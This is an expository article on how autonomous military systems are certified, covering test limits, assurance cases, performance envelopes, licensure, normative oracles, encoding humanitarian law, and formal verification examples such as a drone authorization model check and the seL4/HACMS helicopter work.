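# Formal verification, licensure and performance envelopes in the certification of autonomous military systems

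## What certifying an autonomous military system requires

An autonomous military system is an aircraft, ground vehicle, vessel or other machine that chooses and carries out physical actions without continuous human control. Before armed forces use one, an authority normally has to certify it by formally finding, on evidence, that it meets a stated standard. For conventional equipment, much of that evidence comes from test and evaluation (T&E), in which people try out the equipment before and after it enters service and judge the results. An autonomous system will face far more situations than anyone can test, so engineers and officials have proposed three further approaches. Formal verification proves mathematically that software has stated properties, a performance envelope limits where and how the system may operate, and licensure permits its use for named missions and conditions as evidence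 accumulates.

It has been clear for some time that certifying autonomous systems requires more than testing. In 2010 the US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* study found that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but lacked suitable ways to verify them, which kept all but the least autonomous from being certified. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) repeated this finding. A working group drawn from the services' laboratories and test centers wrote the strategy, and later work on certifying autonomy builds on the difficulties the strategy lists.

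### The machine and its operator

Regulations, standards and certification are often confused. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define regulations as rules that an acknowledged authority sets for safe design and operation, and standards as documents, usually written by expert panels, that guide people in showing compliance. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies, which they describe as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. The Pentagon's process is similar. The Department of Defense's working group pointed out that test results do not by themselves amount to accepting a risk or granting authority to operate. Testers give their evidence to a certification board and ultimately to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether an acquisition program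 may proceed. The board and the official judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Commanders, crews and bystanders depend on that judgment, mostly without seeing the evidence.

Certification in US naval aviation leaves much to the operator. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) describes how the Naval Air Systems Command clears a new aircraft, weapon or piece of software for flight. The evidence ranges from an expert's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis. Specialists each review it in their own technical area, and officials combine the reviews into one clearance. (A separate handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, collects the US military's airworthiness criteria.) The officials certify only that a *qualified pilot* can safely complete the aircraft's mission.

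Different people decide who is a qualified pilot, and they use different methods. A Navy helicopter pilot works toward the rank of aircraft commander during a squadron tour of about 36 months, logging flight hours, completing a syllabus and passing an oral board. Even then, the commanding officer withholds the designation until they trust the pilot's decisions when things go wrong. Training to land at an unprepared site, such as a field beside a highway or a gap between city buildings, takes 17 events and 36 flight hours. The pilot learns to weigh the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available engine power. The skill is hard, and Costello and Xu count several fatal mishaps over 15 years in which naval aviators' decisions led to failed landings.

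Removing the pilot from the cockpit does not by itself change this arrangement. The Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter flies with nobody aboard, but an operator on the surface is responsible for it and programs parts of the mission in advance. If the radio link fails, the aircraft flies to a preplanned point and lands there without evaluating the ground. A person had already judged whether that point was suitable before takeoff.

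Costello (2020) argues in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* that once no human is in the loop, the commanding officer's trust process disappears and nothing in the engineering process replaces it. Costello and Xu (2023) note in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* that the engineers' standards assume a human who controls or at least monitors the aircraft. The machine would therefore be validly certified as equipment, though nobody had examined its decisions. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned of this problem in civil aviation in 2014. Assessing aircraft and crew separately worked because the two sets of standards were largely independent, but they stop being independent when human and machine share the thinking.

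Judgment also includes knowing when to break a rule. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a driver who briefly crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They add that an assessor may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did, since a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored has a fault, while one that speeds because it has no other way to avoid an accident may not.

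Costello analyzed flight-test data from an experimental autonomous helicopter that picks its own landing site using sensors. It could do this under controlled conditions but not in conditions that nobody had anticipated. On one flight it rejected a site that the safety pilot considered usable. On January 23, 2018, its internal picture of the surroundings was wrong, and it would have flown into trees if the safety pilot had not taken over. A handful of flights by one prototype cannot yield a failure rate, but they show a human supplying the judgment that the equipment certificate depends on. Without that human, much of the responsibility for safety passes from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

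### Autonomy, AI and learning

Autonomy concerns what people delegate to a machine, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one means of doing the delegated task. The guidebook illustrates the difference with an autonomous ground vehicle. One component uses machine learning to interpret camera images, and another plans the route, perhaps entirely by applying hand-written rules to a road database. A third combines their outputs and decides when to brake or steer. The vehicle could still be autonomous if none of its components used machine learning. Testers can examine each component alone, but they still have to test the assembled vehicle on its mission. Ordinary automation, such as an autopilot that holds altitude, gives a predetermined response to a well-defined task, whereas an autonomous system has to respond to situations that its designers did not program.

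Whether a component follows written rules matters a good deal for certification. If engineers wrote a rule for stop signs, a reviewer can find and read it. A learning-based component, usually a neural network, gets its behavior from training on data, so it has no such rule to read. The guidebook describes a vision component that might order a stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It could pass every test that uses ordinary stop signs, and the fault would appear on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data. Rule-based programs can also be too large to analyze.

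Engineers can freeze a network once training ends, which fixes its internal values. Unless they have built in some randomness, the same input then keeps producing the same output, so earlier test results still apply. With online learning, training continues in the field. For example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches might adapt by avoiding brown surfaces, and its users may barely notice the change until they send it across brown terrain. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, concludes that the test phase for such systems may never end.

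In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) recommends asking which properties make a system's behavior hard to predict, instead of arguing over which systems count as "autonomous", a debate that can go on indefinitely. These properties include opacity, change over time, and sharp jumps in response between similar conditions. An autonomous system with none of them poses no new assurance problem.

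### Four difficulties in testing

The Department of Defense's working group named four difficulties: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behavior and human-machine communication. Tate and colleagues observe that none of these is unique to autonomy, but autonomy makes all of them worse.

State-space explosion is the exponential growth in the number of distinct situations as relevant factors are added. If 20 factors affect how an autonomous supply truck drives (rain, sun angle, surface hardness, pedestrians and so on), and each has only three settings, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. At one trial a minute, testing them all would take more than 6,600 years. Five more factors raise the total to about 847 billion. The 2025 guidebook puts the number for autonomous systems in the billions to trillions. With much conventional equipment, testers can sample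 a few points and assume that performance varies smoothly between them. Tate warns that testers can't rely on this with autonomous systems, because performance may not vary smoothly and they may not know all the factors.

Unpredictable environments would be a problem even with unlimited time for trials. An autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS may perform well in the low-intensity conflict it was designed for, but commanders may then need it in a major war where GPS is unavailable. Adversaries also try to hide their plans from test designers, and they respond to what the aircraft does, so its own actions help determine the conditions it meets next.

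Emergent behavior comes from unintended interactions between parts of a system or between whole systems. On an autonomous undersea vehicle, for example, the acoustic communications array may interfere with the sonar. The vehicle can then fail to detect an obstacle even if each device has passed its own tests. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires testers to analyze such unanticipated behavior.

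Human-machine communication covers the handoffs and exchanges between a system and its operators. In missile defense, an operator may have only seconds to respond to an incoming munition. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that the operator may fail to intercept in time, or may blindly trust or blindly distrust what the machine recommends. Either way, a human is formally present but contributes no real judgment. Tate asserts that real-time teaming with humans demands a more sophisticated certification case than full autonomy would. He offers no proof, though the missile-defense example supports his claim.

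### What a system will not do

Test and evaluation has mostly established what a system *can* do. Certifying an autonomous system also requires establishing what it *will not* do. Forty safe landings are good evidence that a helicopter can land itself, but weak evidence that it will never descend onto a person, because that claim covers every future landing, including those in conditions unlike any of the forty. Even showing that a failure is rare takes many trials.

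Current naval practice requires testers to characterize an aircraft under all possible conditions. This is impractical for an autonomous system, so Costello and Xu (2023) propose certifying limits that the system will not cross, without specifying its exact behavior within them. Prohibitions alone are not enough, because an aircraft could avoid every obstacle by never leaving the hangar. A useful certificate therefore needs both what computer scientists call safety claims, about what must never happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. They can show that any claim about a system's dependability breaks down into these two kinds.

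### The assurance case

An assurance case, which some sources call a dependability case, sets out a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. People tend to leave out the argument, and Tate reminds testers that "a pile of evidence is not an argument." The practice grew out of the safety cases that European industries used for nuclear plants, transport and avionics.

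Suppose an autonomous aircraft flying at 30 meters per second is claimed to be safe from hitting buildings. Tests show that its sensors detect buildings at 400 meters, and analysis shows that it needs 8 seconds to turn away, during which it covers at most 240 meters. The argument is that the aircraft always has room to turn because 400 exceeds 240. If fog cuts the detection range to 200 meters, the clear-weather tests and the analysis of the turn are still accurate, but the argument no longer supports the claim. Someone reading only the test reports could miss this, whereas someone reading the argument would see that it depends on visibility.

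Evidence can concern the product or the process used to develop it. The usual sources are exhaustive tests, statistical sampling, proofs, monitors and trained operators, and autonomy weakens several of these. Assurance cases also have weaknesses. In 2015 a Department of Defense working group found that they were subjective, mostly written by hand, and often not reusable from one program to another.

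### Three approaches

Formal verification checks whether a program or a mathematical model of a system meets a specification, which is a statement of required or forbidden behavior precise enough to prove or disprove. It either proves that the specification holds in every case the model covers or finds a case in which it fails. Some methods derive the result as a theorem, while others search all possible executions. For the aircraft above, engineers might prove that the software always commands a turn when the sensors report a building within 240 meters, but this would not prove that the sensors report every building.

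A performance envelope is a boundary around the conditions and behavior within which the system may act autonomously, based on test data, engineering limits and mission needs. The idea comes from crewed flight. Engineers set the limits and pilots must stay inside them, according to a University of Maryland account of Costello's work. An envelope for the example might bar flight in fog, or cap the speed in fog at 20 meters per second, so that an 8-second turn covers only 160 meters. An autonomous system has no pilot to observe the limits, so something else has to enforce them. One method is runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system in operation and overrides it before it breaks a limit. Costello and Xu's 2020 design lets a helicopter choose its own landing spot inside the envelope and makes it revert to predetermined behavior at the edge.

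Under licensure, an authority weighs all the evidence accumulated about a system, which can include proofs, test results, the developer's record and experience in the field. It then permits the system's use for specified missions, in specified environments, under specified human supervision. Tate and colleagues compare this with a driver's license, which an authority grants on evidence such as age, a training course and a road test, and which does not entitle the holder to drive a bus. An authority might first license a reconnaissance aircraft for daytime flights in fair weather and light wind, then widen the permission as evidence comes in from the field. A license means that the authority has found the assurance sufficient for the permitted use, not that the system's dependability is beyond doubt. How much assurance is sufficient depends on the mission and the consequences of a failure.

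## Turning requirements into standards that can be checked

Proofs, performance envelopes and licenses all depend on comparing what a system does with what someone has decided it should do. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats writing that standard as a separate step before verification, because verification builds confidence only that a system meets its requirements. If a requirement is wrong, a system proved to meet it will reliably do the wrong thing.

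### From ordinary language to a measurement

Commanders state what they need in ordinary language, and engineers have to turn it into something they can measure. In the companion volume to their licensure study, Tate and colleagues do this for an imaginary autonomous tractor-trailer. "Stops at red lights" becomes a requirement that the brakes stop the truck within a set number of meters of the light or the line painted on the road. "Arrives on time" becomes the predicted arrival time minus the actual one, and "no flat tires" becomes a pressure between 50 and 60 pounds per square inch in every tire. Their list gives no measurement for "follows local traffic laws", which covers a whole legal code, parts of which need interpretation.

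Engineers then divide each requirement among the components. To obey a stop sign, the truck must detect the sign, locate it and decide to brake. In the example, the detector must find a sign 50 meters away with a probability above 99.999 percent, since the later steps rely on it. At that rate, a fleet that passes a million stop signs a day could still miss about ten of them. Testers would need roughly 300,000 consecutive detections to support the figure with 95 percent confidence.

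Even then, code that matches its design is not enough. Tate and colleagues point out that even if a robot's path-planning software correctly implements the algorithm its designers chose, someone must still show that the algorithm finds a suitable path in all the conditions the license covers.

### A worked example

Suppose a commander says of a small delivery aircraft, "Do not endanger people on the ground." Nobody can measure "endanger," so engineers ask what could hurt someone. Say the main danger is a loss of power. An aircraft flying 40 meters up at 12 meters per second would fall for about 3 seconds and hit the ground about 34 meters further on, ignoring air resistance. Another 10 meters for flying debris makes 44, which the engineers round up to 50. The requirement is now "stay at least 50 meters, measured horizontally, from every person."

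That number holds only for the assumed height and speed. From 80 meters up, the aircraft would travel about 48 meters before impact, and the debris could land outside the 50-meter limit. The engineers therefore need to record a maximum height along with the distance.

The onboard software cannot measure its distance from a person it has not detected, so "every person" becomes "every detected person". Written as a formula, the rule is:

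d(t, p) ≥ 50 for every time t and every person p in D(t)

Here D(t) is the set of people the sensors have detected at time t, and d(t, p) is the aircraft's horizontal distance from person p in meters. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually hold. Testers can use the same rule to score a flight by subtracting 50 from the closest approach in meters. A closest approach of 62 meters scores +12, and one of 47 meters scores −3. The rule also sets a numerical limit for a safety monitor. If the aircraft takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it needs 24 meters to stop, so the monitor has to start braking when a stationary person is 74 meters ahead.

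Suppose the engineers prove that the software always satisfies the formula, and the sensors detect 99 percent of people. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 10 people. The aircraft could fly over all 10 without breaking the rule, because none of them is in D(t). If the sensors detected nobody, D(t) would always be empty and the formula would be true on every flight. The proof would still be valid, but it does not cover people the sensors miss. To capture what the commander meant, the engineers need a separate requirement for the sensors, perhaps that they detect a standing person at 80 meters with a probability of at least 99.9 percent. The evidence that the sensors meet this requirement will come mostly from tests.

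The formula can also be too strict. If someone steps out of a doorway 30 meters away, the aircraft breaks the rule as soon as its sensors detect the person, whatever it does next. The engineers cannot prove that the aircraft follows the rule unless they assume this never happens or change the rule to require something achievable, such as moving away at once. Such an assumption is a precondition, and Tate and colleagues observe that preconditions translate naturally into restrictions on where a license applies. Here the license might cover open fields but not streets.

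### Safety, liveness and conflicting requirements

The 50-meter rule is a safety property. If the aircraft breaks it, an observer can identify the moment, and nothing that happens later undoes the violation. "The aircraft eventually delivers the supplies" is a liveness property. No test of finite length can refute it, because the delivery might still come after the test ends. Testers can solve this by adding a deadline. "Deliver within 30 minutes of takeoff" can fail at a definite moment, so it is technically a safety property.

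One sentence can contain both kinds. The truck in the example must drive on from a stop sign if and only if the way is clear. The "only if" rules out pulling into traffic, and the "if" rules out waiting forever.

Requirements that make sense separately may still conflict. If somebody stands beside the delivery point for half an hour, the aircraft cannot both keep its distance and meet its deadline. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives a similar example, in which systems engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. Without expertise in autonomy, they may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". Listing the objects to avoid would resolve the conflict but leave a loophole, since no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. The engineers may also specify the behavior in such detail that the autonomy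 designer has nothing left to do. Or they may delete the autonomous behavior as "untestable" and keep only a general statement that gives the designer too little to work with.

According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, or contradictory. They may also rely on subjective judgments, define the behavior badly, or be impossible to test. One reason is that nobody knows exactly which situations the system will meet when the requirement is written. A behavior that is right in some circumstances is wrong in others, so a complete requirement has to cover the circumstances as well as the action. Another reason is that the documents describing how forces will use a system traditionally leave out many assumptions because human readers can fill them in, but the designer of an autonomous system needs them in writing.

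In its guidebook, the Department of Defense advises requirements writers to involve people who have tested autonomous behavior, and to state what the system should do without dictating how, unless the method itself matters. It also advises them to define which decisions the machine should make, check the requirements against one another, and record the operating conditions they have assumed. This advice is sensible, though it takes more work at the start, and the department concedes that some qualitative goals are hard to quantify.

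### Normative oracles

Engineers often cannot write down the right action for every situation, but people can still recognize a bad result. A normative oracle, an independent standard that is often executable code, makes use of this by scoring how good a system's behavior was in a given situation. It has three parts: a standard of desirable and undesirable behavior, a method of comparing observed behavior with that standard, and a way of expressing the result. Tate and colleagues loosely call them "the answer key," "the grader," and "the score."

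For the delivery aircraft, the standard is the 50-meter distance and the score is the smallest margin during the flight. For the comparison, testers could put position trackers on the aircraft and on every person or dummy at the test range. The oracle can then check the distance to everyone, including anyone the onboard software fails to detect. An oracle that relied on the aircraft's own detections would miss the same people.

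Judging an outcome can be much easier than choosing an action. A vehicle choosing a path through rough terrain has to predict how the ground will behave along many possible routes, while an oracle judging the choice afterwards may only need to detect that the vehicle got stuck. But such a simple oracle cannot identify a better route or distinguish a well-chosen path from a lucky one. More powerful oracles compare the behavior with an ideal response. A graded score also helps, because small deviations can reveal a problem even when the system passes. Flights with closest approaches of 75 and 51 meters both satisfy a 50-meter rule, but an engineer would want to investigate the 51-meter flight.

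Oracles can apply to anything from a circuit's voltage to the success of a whole mission. Tate and colleagues expect those in the middle of this range to be the hardest to define. Engineers know what voltage a circuit should have, and anyone can tell whether a driverless car has crashed, but good driving is harder to define. A car may wait too long at a green light, make too many left turns at busy times, or brake in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. Scoring this requires looking at a whole stretch of driving, and sometimes requires a human expert. Tate and colleagues consider these mid-range oracles the most useful for a licensing decision.

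Other oracles check a system's internal state. For instance, the numerical weights in a machine-learning algorithm should settle as it learns. If they keep oscillating, an oracle can give the system a poor score even though its decisions have been reasonable so far.

### The Boeing 787 transponder

Developers sometimes build an oracle's check into the system itself, where it triggers a correction. Because the check is then part of the system, judging how well the correction works requires a new oracle. Tate and colleagues cite the Boeing 787 airliner as a warning of what happens without one.

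The 787's transponder broadcasts the aircraft's position to air traffic controllers. On July 1, 2014, Canadian controllers saw a 787 apparently stray up to 38 nautical miles from its planned track, FlightGlobal reported. The pilots insisted that their instruments showed them on course, and then the aircraft jumped back to its route on the controllers' screens. *Boeing 787 position flaw* (Ladkin, 2016) cites a presentation that counted 15 such flights by seven aircraft up to April 2015. In every case the aircraft was where it should have been.

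The aircraft's internal network occasionally sent a packet of position data that contained the latitude or the longitude but not both. The transponder software then estimated the position by extending the previous track until a complete packet arrived. If the aircraft had just turned, the estimate continued in the old direction. At 480 knots, after a 30-degree turn, the aircraft would move away from its old track at 4 nautical miles a minute, so a 38-mile error would take more than nine minutes to build up.

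According to Tate and colleagues, the developers had placed an oracle for misaligned packets inside the routine that handled them. They set no standard for the routine's behavior and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. An oracle that compared the broadcast position with an independent record of the true position could have exposed the fault, if the tests had included enough turns.

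Boeing denied any safety concern, because controllers also had radar. In November 2018, however, the Federal Aviation Administration published an order requiring airlines to replace certain 787 surveillance software (Federal Register, 2018). It warned that incorrect position and altitude data could lead to mid-air collisions. The order describes the fault only in general terms, so it may cover more than the split packets.

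### Legal and ethical rules

Some requirements are hard to turn into standards that can be checked. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, keep each attack proportionate and take all feasible precautions beforehand. An attack is proportionate if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

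Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, try to turn these duties into calculations. They start from NATO's targeting procedure, the series of assessments that commanders make before using force. Each possible attack, meaning a combination of target, weapon and delivery method, gets one number for its expected military advantage and another for its expected incidental harm. An attack is illegal if its ratio of advantage to harm falls below a fixed threshold. The system chooses the remaining attack with the highest feasible ratio.

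Suppose the legal threshold is two units of advantage for each unit of harm. One commander scores a strike at 8 for advantage and 2 for harm, so the ratio is 4 and the strike is legal. Another commander, who cares more about a nearby museum, scores the harm at 5. The ratio falls to 1.6 and the same strike is illegal, even though both commanders did the arithmetic correctly.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that all commanders would agree 5 civilian deaths are better than 10, but that equally reasonable commanders may disagree about how destroying a museum compares with destroying a hotel that has civilians inside. The law allows for this by asking what a reasonable attacker would have concluded in the circumstances. A program with one fixed ratio replaces that range of reasonable judgments with a single answer.

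Hindsight is less useful here too, because an attack's legality depends on what the commander could foresee beforehand. An oracle that counted deaths afterwards would measure the wrong thing, since a reckless strike may happen to kill nobody.

Other researchers have tried simpler numbers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models' targeting decisions, sets thresholds for acceptable civilian harm using the non-combatant casualty value from US military practice. Software can easily check such a threshold, but a casualty limit alone leaves out military advantage. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) calculates a proportionality score in a simulation of a human and an AI tool making the assessment together. In that model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, and in one simulated case it drops below zero.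 Legally, the advantage of destroying a target should not depend on who made the assessment, so this score probably does not measure proportionality.

Telling combatants from civilians is difficult for a different reason, which is that it can depend on what a person intends. Zurek and colleagues expect software to distinguish military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but they admit that it would be hard to identify civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. Such civilians lose their protection from attack while they take part. Someone digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. A camera image may be the same in both cases, and improving its quality would not reveal the person's intent.

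Attempts to program ethics more generally have a similar problem. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then picks the least unethical action under that ranking. Engineers may be able to prove that a program following such rules chooses correctly. However, the system relies on outside components to identify which principles each action would violate, and a wrong label leads to a wrong choice, just as a missed person did in the 50-meter example.

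Ethical principles are abstract, so a programmer has to choose a single interpretation of each one, deciding, for example, whether a late delivery of medicine counts as harm. Principles also conflict, and ranking them for a machine means taking a side in old philosophical disputes. Some researchers instead have machines learn from examples of better and worse actions. Charisi and colleagues doubt that this avoids the choice of a moral theory, because somebody still decides which features of an action the machine should take into account. Learned systems are also hard to certify against any particular requirement.

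The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon concedes in the guidebook that there are no clear, established standards for implementing or testing these principles in autonomous systems.

Commanders do not have to delegate all of these judgments. In the design by Zurek and colleagues, a separate module performs each legal test, so a commander could decide whether an attack is proportionate and let the drone choose the least harmful way to carry it out. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) likewise expects that weighing a threat against the risks of a response will usually involve human control. Commanders remain legally responsible for the attack whatever they delegate, and they have to know enough about the system's reliability and likely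 behavior to justify relying on it.

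## Proving properties of conventional software and decision logic

Once engineers have a specification precise enough to check, they can try to prove that a program always meets it. The two main methods are model checking, which searches every state that the program or a simplified model of it can reach, and theorem proving, which deduces step by step that the program meets the specification. Both suit conventional software, whose rules somebody wrote down. An aircraft that uses neural networks to interpret camera images still contains much conventional software, including its operating system, the code that reads incoming messages, and often the logic that decides what to do next.

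### Model checking a drone with 12 states

Imagine an armed drone with three modes: transit, search and strike. Its radio link to the operator is up or down, and the operator's authorization to attack is on or off. Each combination is a state, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The software enables weapon release whenever the drone is in strike mode and authorization is on. The commander requires that the software never enable release while the link is down.

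The engineers first describe how the state can change, one event at a time. The drone goes from transit to search when it reaches its area, from search to strike when it identifies a target, and back to transit when it has finished. The operator can switch authorization on or off, but only while the link is up. The link can drop or return at any moment. The drone starts in transit, with the link up and authorization off.

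Next they write the rule in temporal logic, whose two main symbols are □, meaning "always", and ◇, meaning "eventually". With ⇒ for "implies", the rule is:

□(release enabled ⇒ link up)

The position of the box changes the formula's meaning. "Release enabled ⇒ □(link up)" would mean that if release is enabled now, the link stays up forever, which no one could guarantee for a radio link.

The model checker begins at the starting state and lists every state that one event can produce. It tests the rule in each, then repeats the process from every state it has not seen before. It stops when it finds a violation or runs out of new states. In this design it can reach all 12 states, and one of them breaks the rule. The checker prints the path that led there:

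| Step | Event | Mode | Link | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | transit | up | off |
| 1 | Drone reaches its area | search | up | off |
| 2 | Operator authorizes an attack | search | up | on |
| 3 | Link drops | search | down | on |
| 4 | Drone identifies a target | strike | down | on |

The fault is that authorization remains in force after the link is lost. After step 3, the operator can no longer withdraw permission, whatever the drone finds. A reviewer could easily miss this because no single step looks wrong.

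The engineers fix the design by making the loss of the link cancel authorization in the same step. The system can then no longer reach the three states that combine a lost link with an active authorization. The checker visits the other nine states and confirms that the rule holds in all of them.

The engineers could also pass the check by leaving authorization alone and blocking release while the link is down. But the old authorization would take effect again when the link came back, and the drone could fire on permission the operator gave an hour earlier. The commander would be unlikely to want this, but the rule allows it. The engineers would need a second rule to prevent it, and the checker cannot detect that it is missing.

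A person could list twelve states on a sheet of paper. If the engineers add ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether the battery is low or the camera is working, the count rises to 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288, which a computer can still handle easily. With 40 such variables, the count would be about 13 trillion.

### Proving it as a theorem

A person can prove the repaired design correct without listing its states. The claim to prove is that whenever the link is down, authorization is off. It is true at the start, because the link is up. It also stays true after every possible event:

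- If the link drops, the software cancels authorization.
- If the link returns, it is no longer down, so the claim holds trivially.
- The operator can switch authorization on only while the link is up.
- A change of mode affects neither the link nor authorization.

So, by induction, the claim always holds, and since release requires authorization, the commander's rule holds too. Adding forty variables would not lengthen the proof if none of them affected the link or authorization.

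Choosing which claim to prove takes skill, because the same argument fails if it starts from the commander's rule itself. A drone that is searching with the link down and authorization on obeys the rule but breaks it one event later, when it identifies a target. The person writing the proof has to notice that the repaired drone never enters that state, and prove this stronger fact first.

For real programs, people write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. They supply the steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a company that specializes in these methods, calls proof assistants the most powerful and trusted tools in the field, but adds that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write.

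### When the answer is a probability

Cancelling authorization might not always work. Suppose it fails in one link loss out of 1,000, and the link drops in one minute out of 100. A probabilistic model checker uses these rates to calculate how likely the drone is to reach a forbidden state. If the drone spends an hour in strike mode, and the operator renews authorization after each interruption, the probability is about 60 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 6 in 10,000.

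Statistical model checking estimates the same figure by running the model many times with random events. Ten thousand simulated hours would contain about six violations on average. This works for models too large to search, but it gives an estimate, not a proof. To support a claim of fewer than one violation in a million hours with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3 million simulated hours without a violation. An enemy will choose when to jam the link, so a figure of one minute in 100 from peacetime flights may be of little use to either method in war.

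### Checking an aircraft against the rules of the air

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners tried model checking on the decisions that a pilot would normally make. British pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, a regulation of about 15,000 words. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) translates three of these rules into temporal logic. They require an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on, to make its turns to the left near an airfield unless told otherwise, and not to taxi without permission.

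The first two rules can conflict, since an aircraft near an airfield may meet another head-on. The researchers dealt with this by making the formula for left turns apply only if nothing is approaching. They then modeled the aircraft's decision-making program, with advice from BAE Systems, the British defense company. Using a model checker called SPIN, they found that the program obeyed all three rules. Sensor warnings in the model arrived at arbitrary moments, so SPIN could check every order in which they might come. But the model did not include the physical world, so the researchers had to leave out any rule that involved a height or a distance.

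A later study removed that restriction. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, built a virtual aircraft whose decisions came from a program called the Executive. It decides when to taxi, take off, change route or avoid another aircraft, and leaves the details of steering to a flight control system. The researchers wrote 23 properties for it. Eight came from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 came largely from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule. Some examples are:

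- The Executive checks the fuel level before it taxis, cruises or begins its approach.
- It never stops checking for messages from air traffic control.
- If it learns that airspace on its route has closed, it eventually diverts.
- Once it has completed the mission, it eventually stops trying to complete it.

Nobody would need to tell a human pilot the last of these.

Most of the properties concern what the Executive "believes", a programmer's term for the information it has stored. One property is that if the Executive believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The researchers used this one formula for three rules about collisions. It guarantees much less than those rules require, because it sets no deadline and leads to a safe flight only if the sensors detect the other aircraft, the route planner finds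 a way around it and the flight controls follow that route. The researchers state these assumptions for each rule.

Checking that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others required adding positions, speeds and headings to the model. In the simulated encounter, an intruder flew straight at the aircraft and never gave way. The checker repeated this encounter for 1,001 sensor ranges, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one meter, and the aircraft kept the required distance every time.

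The researchers then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the model's aircraft passed 1,129 feet from the intruder, while the simulator's passed 820 feet away. Much of the difference arose because the modeled aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second and so needed about 13 seconds. When the researchers put the slower turn into the model, its closest approach fell to 929 feet. They suspected that part of the remaining 109 feet came from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn.

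All of these distances satisfy a 500-foot rule, but if the rule had required 900 feet, the corrected model would have passed and the simulated aircraft would have failed. The simulator was also only a model, and no real aircraft was flown.

The checker also found a fault that simulation had missed. The Executive received its fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted the old figure at only two of them. It could therefore hold two fuel levels at once and approve a route based on the wrong one. In the simulator, the aircraft had always carried enough fuel for this not to matter. The checker found the fault in under six minutes. After the researchers added the missing deletion, the checker took almost two hours to confirm that the property held, although it recorded only 365 new states. It was slow because it executed the actual program, some 1.7 billion instructions, instead of a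 simplified model.

Adding detail to a model can make the checker miss cases. In a simple model, where a collision warning is either on or off, the checker tries both. In a detailed model, the intruder might never come close enough to trigger the warning, so the checker would never examine the Executive's response. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

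### seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter

The best-known proof of a working operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel that researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. The researchers wrote a mathematical specification of everything the kernel should do, then proved in Isabelle that its C code meets the specification. Later proofs showed that the kernel can prevent one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

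The effort required explains why few others followed. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying 8,700 lines of C required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of code.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a crew. On Little Bird's mission computer, they left the ordinary Linux system that handled the camera unverified and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software.

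DARPA also hired a red team, a group of friendly hackers, to attack the aircraft. Before the rebuild, they could break in easily. Afterwards, they had six weeks and full control of the camera's Linux system, a better starting position than most real attackers would have, and they still could not reach the critical software. This result is useful evidence of security, though not proof, because the attack tested the assembled machine, including parts that the proofs left out. It concerns only protection from intruders, and a helicopter with a perfectly secure kernel can still make bad decisions, such as choosing an unsuitable landing site.

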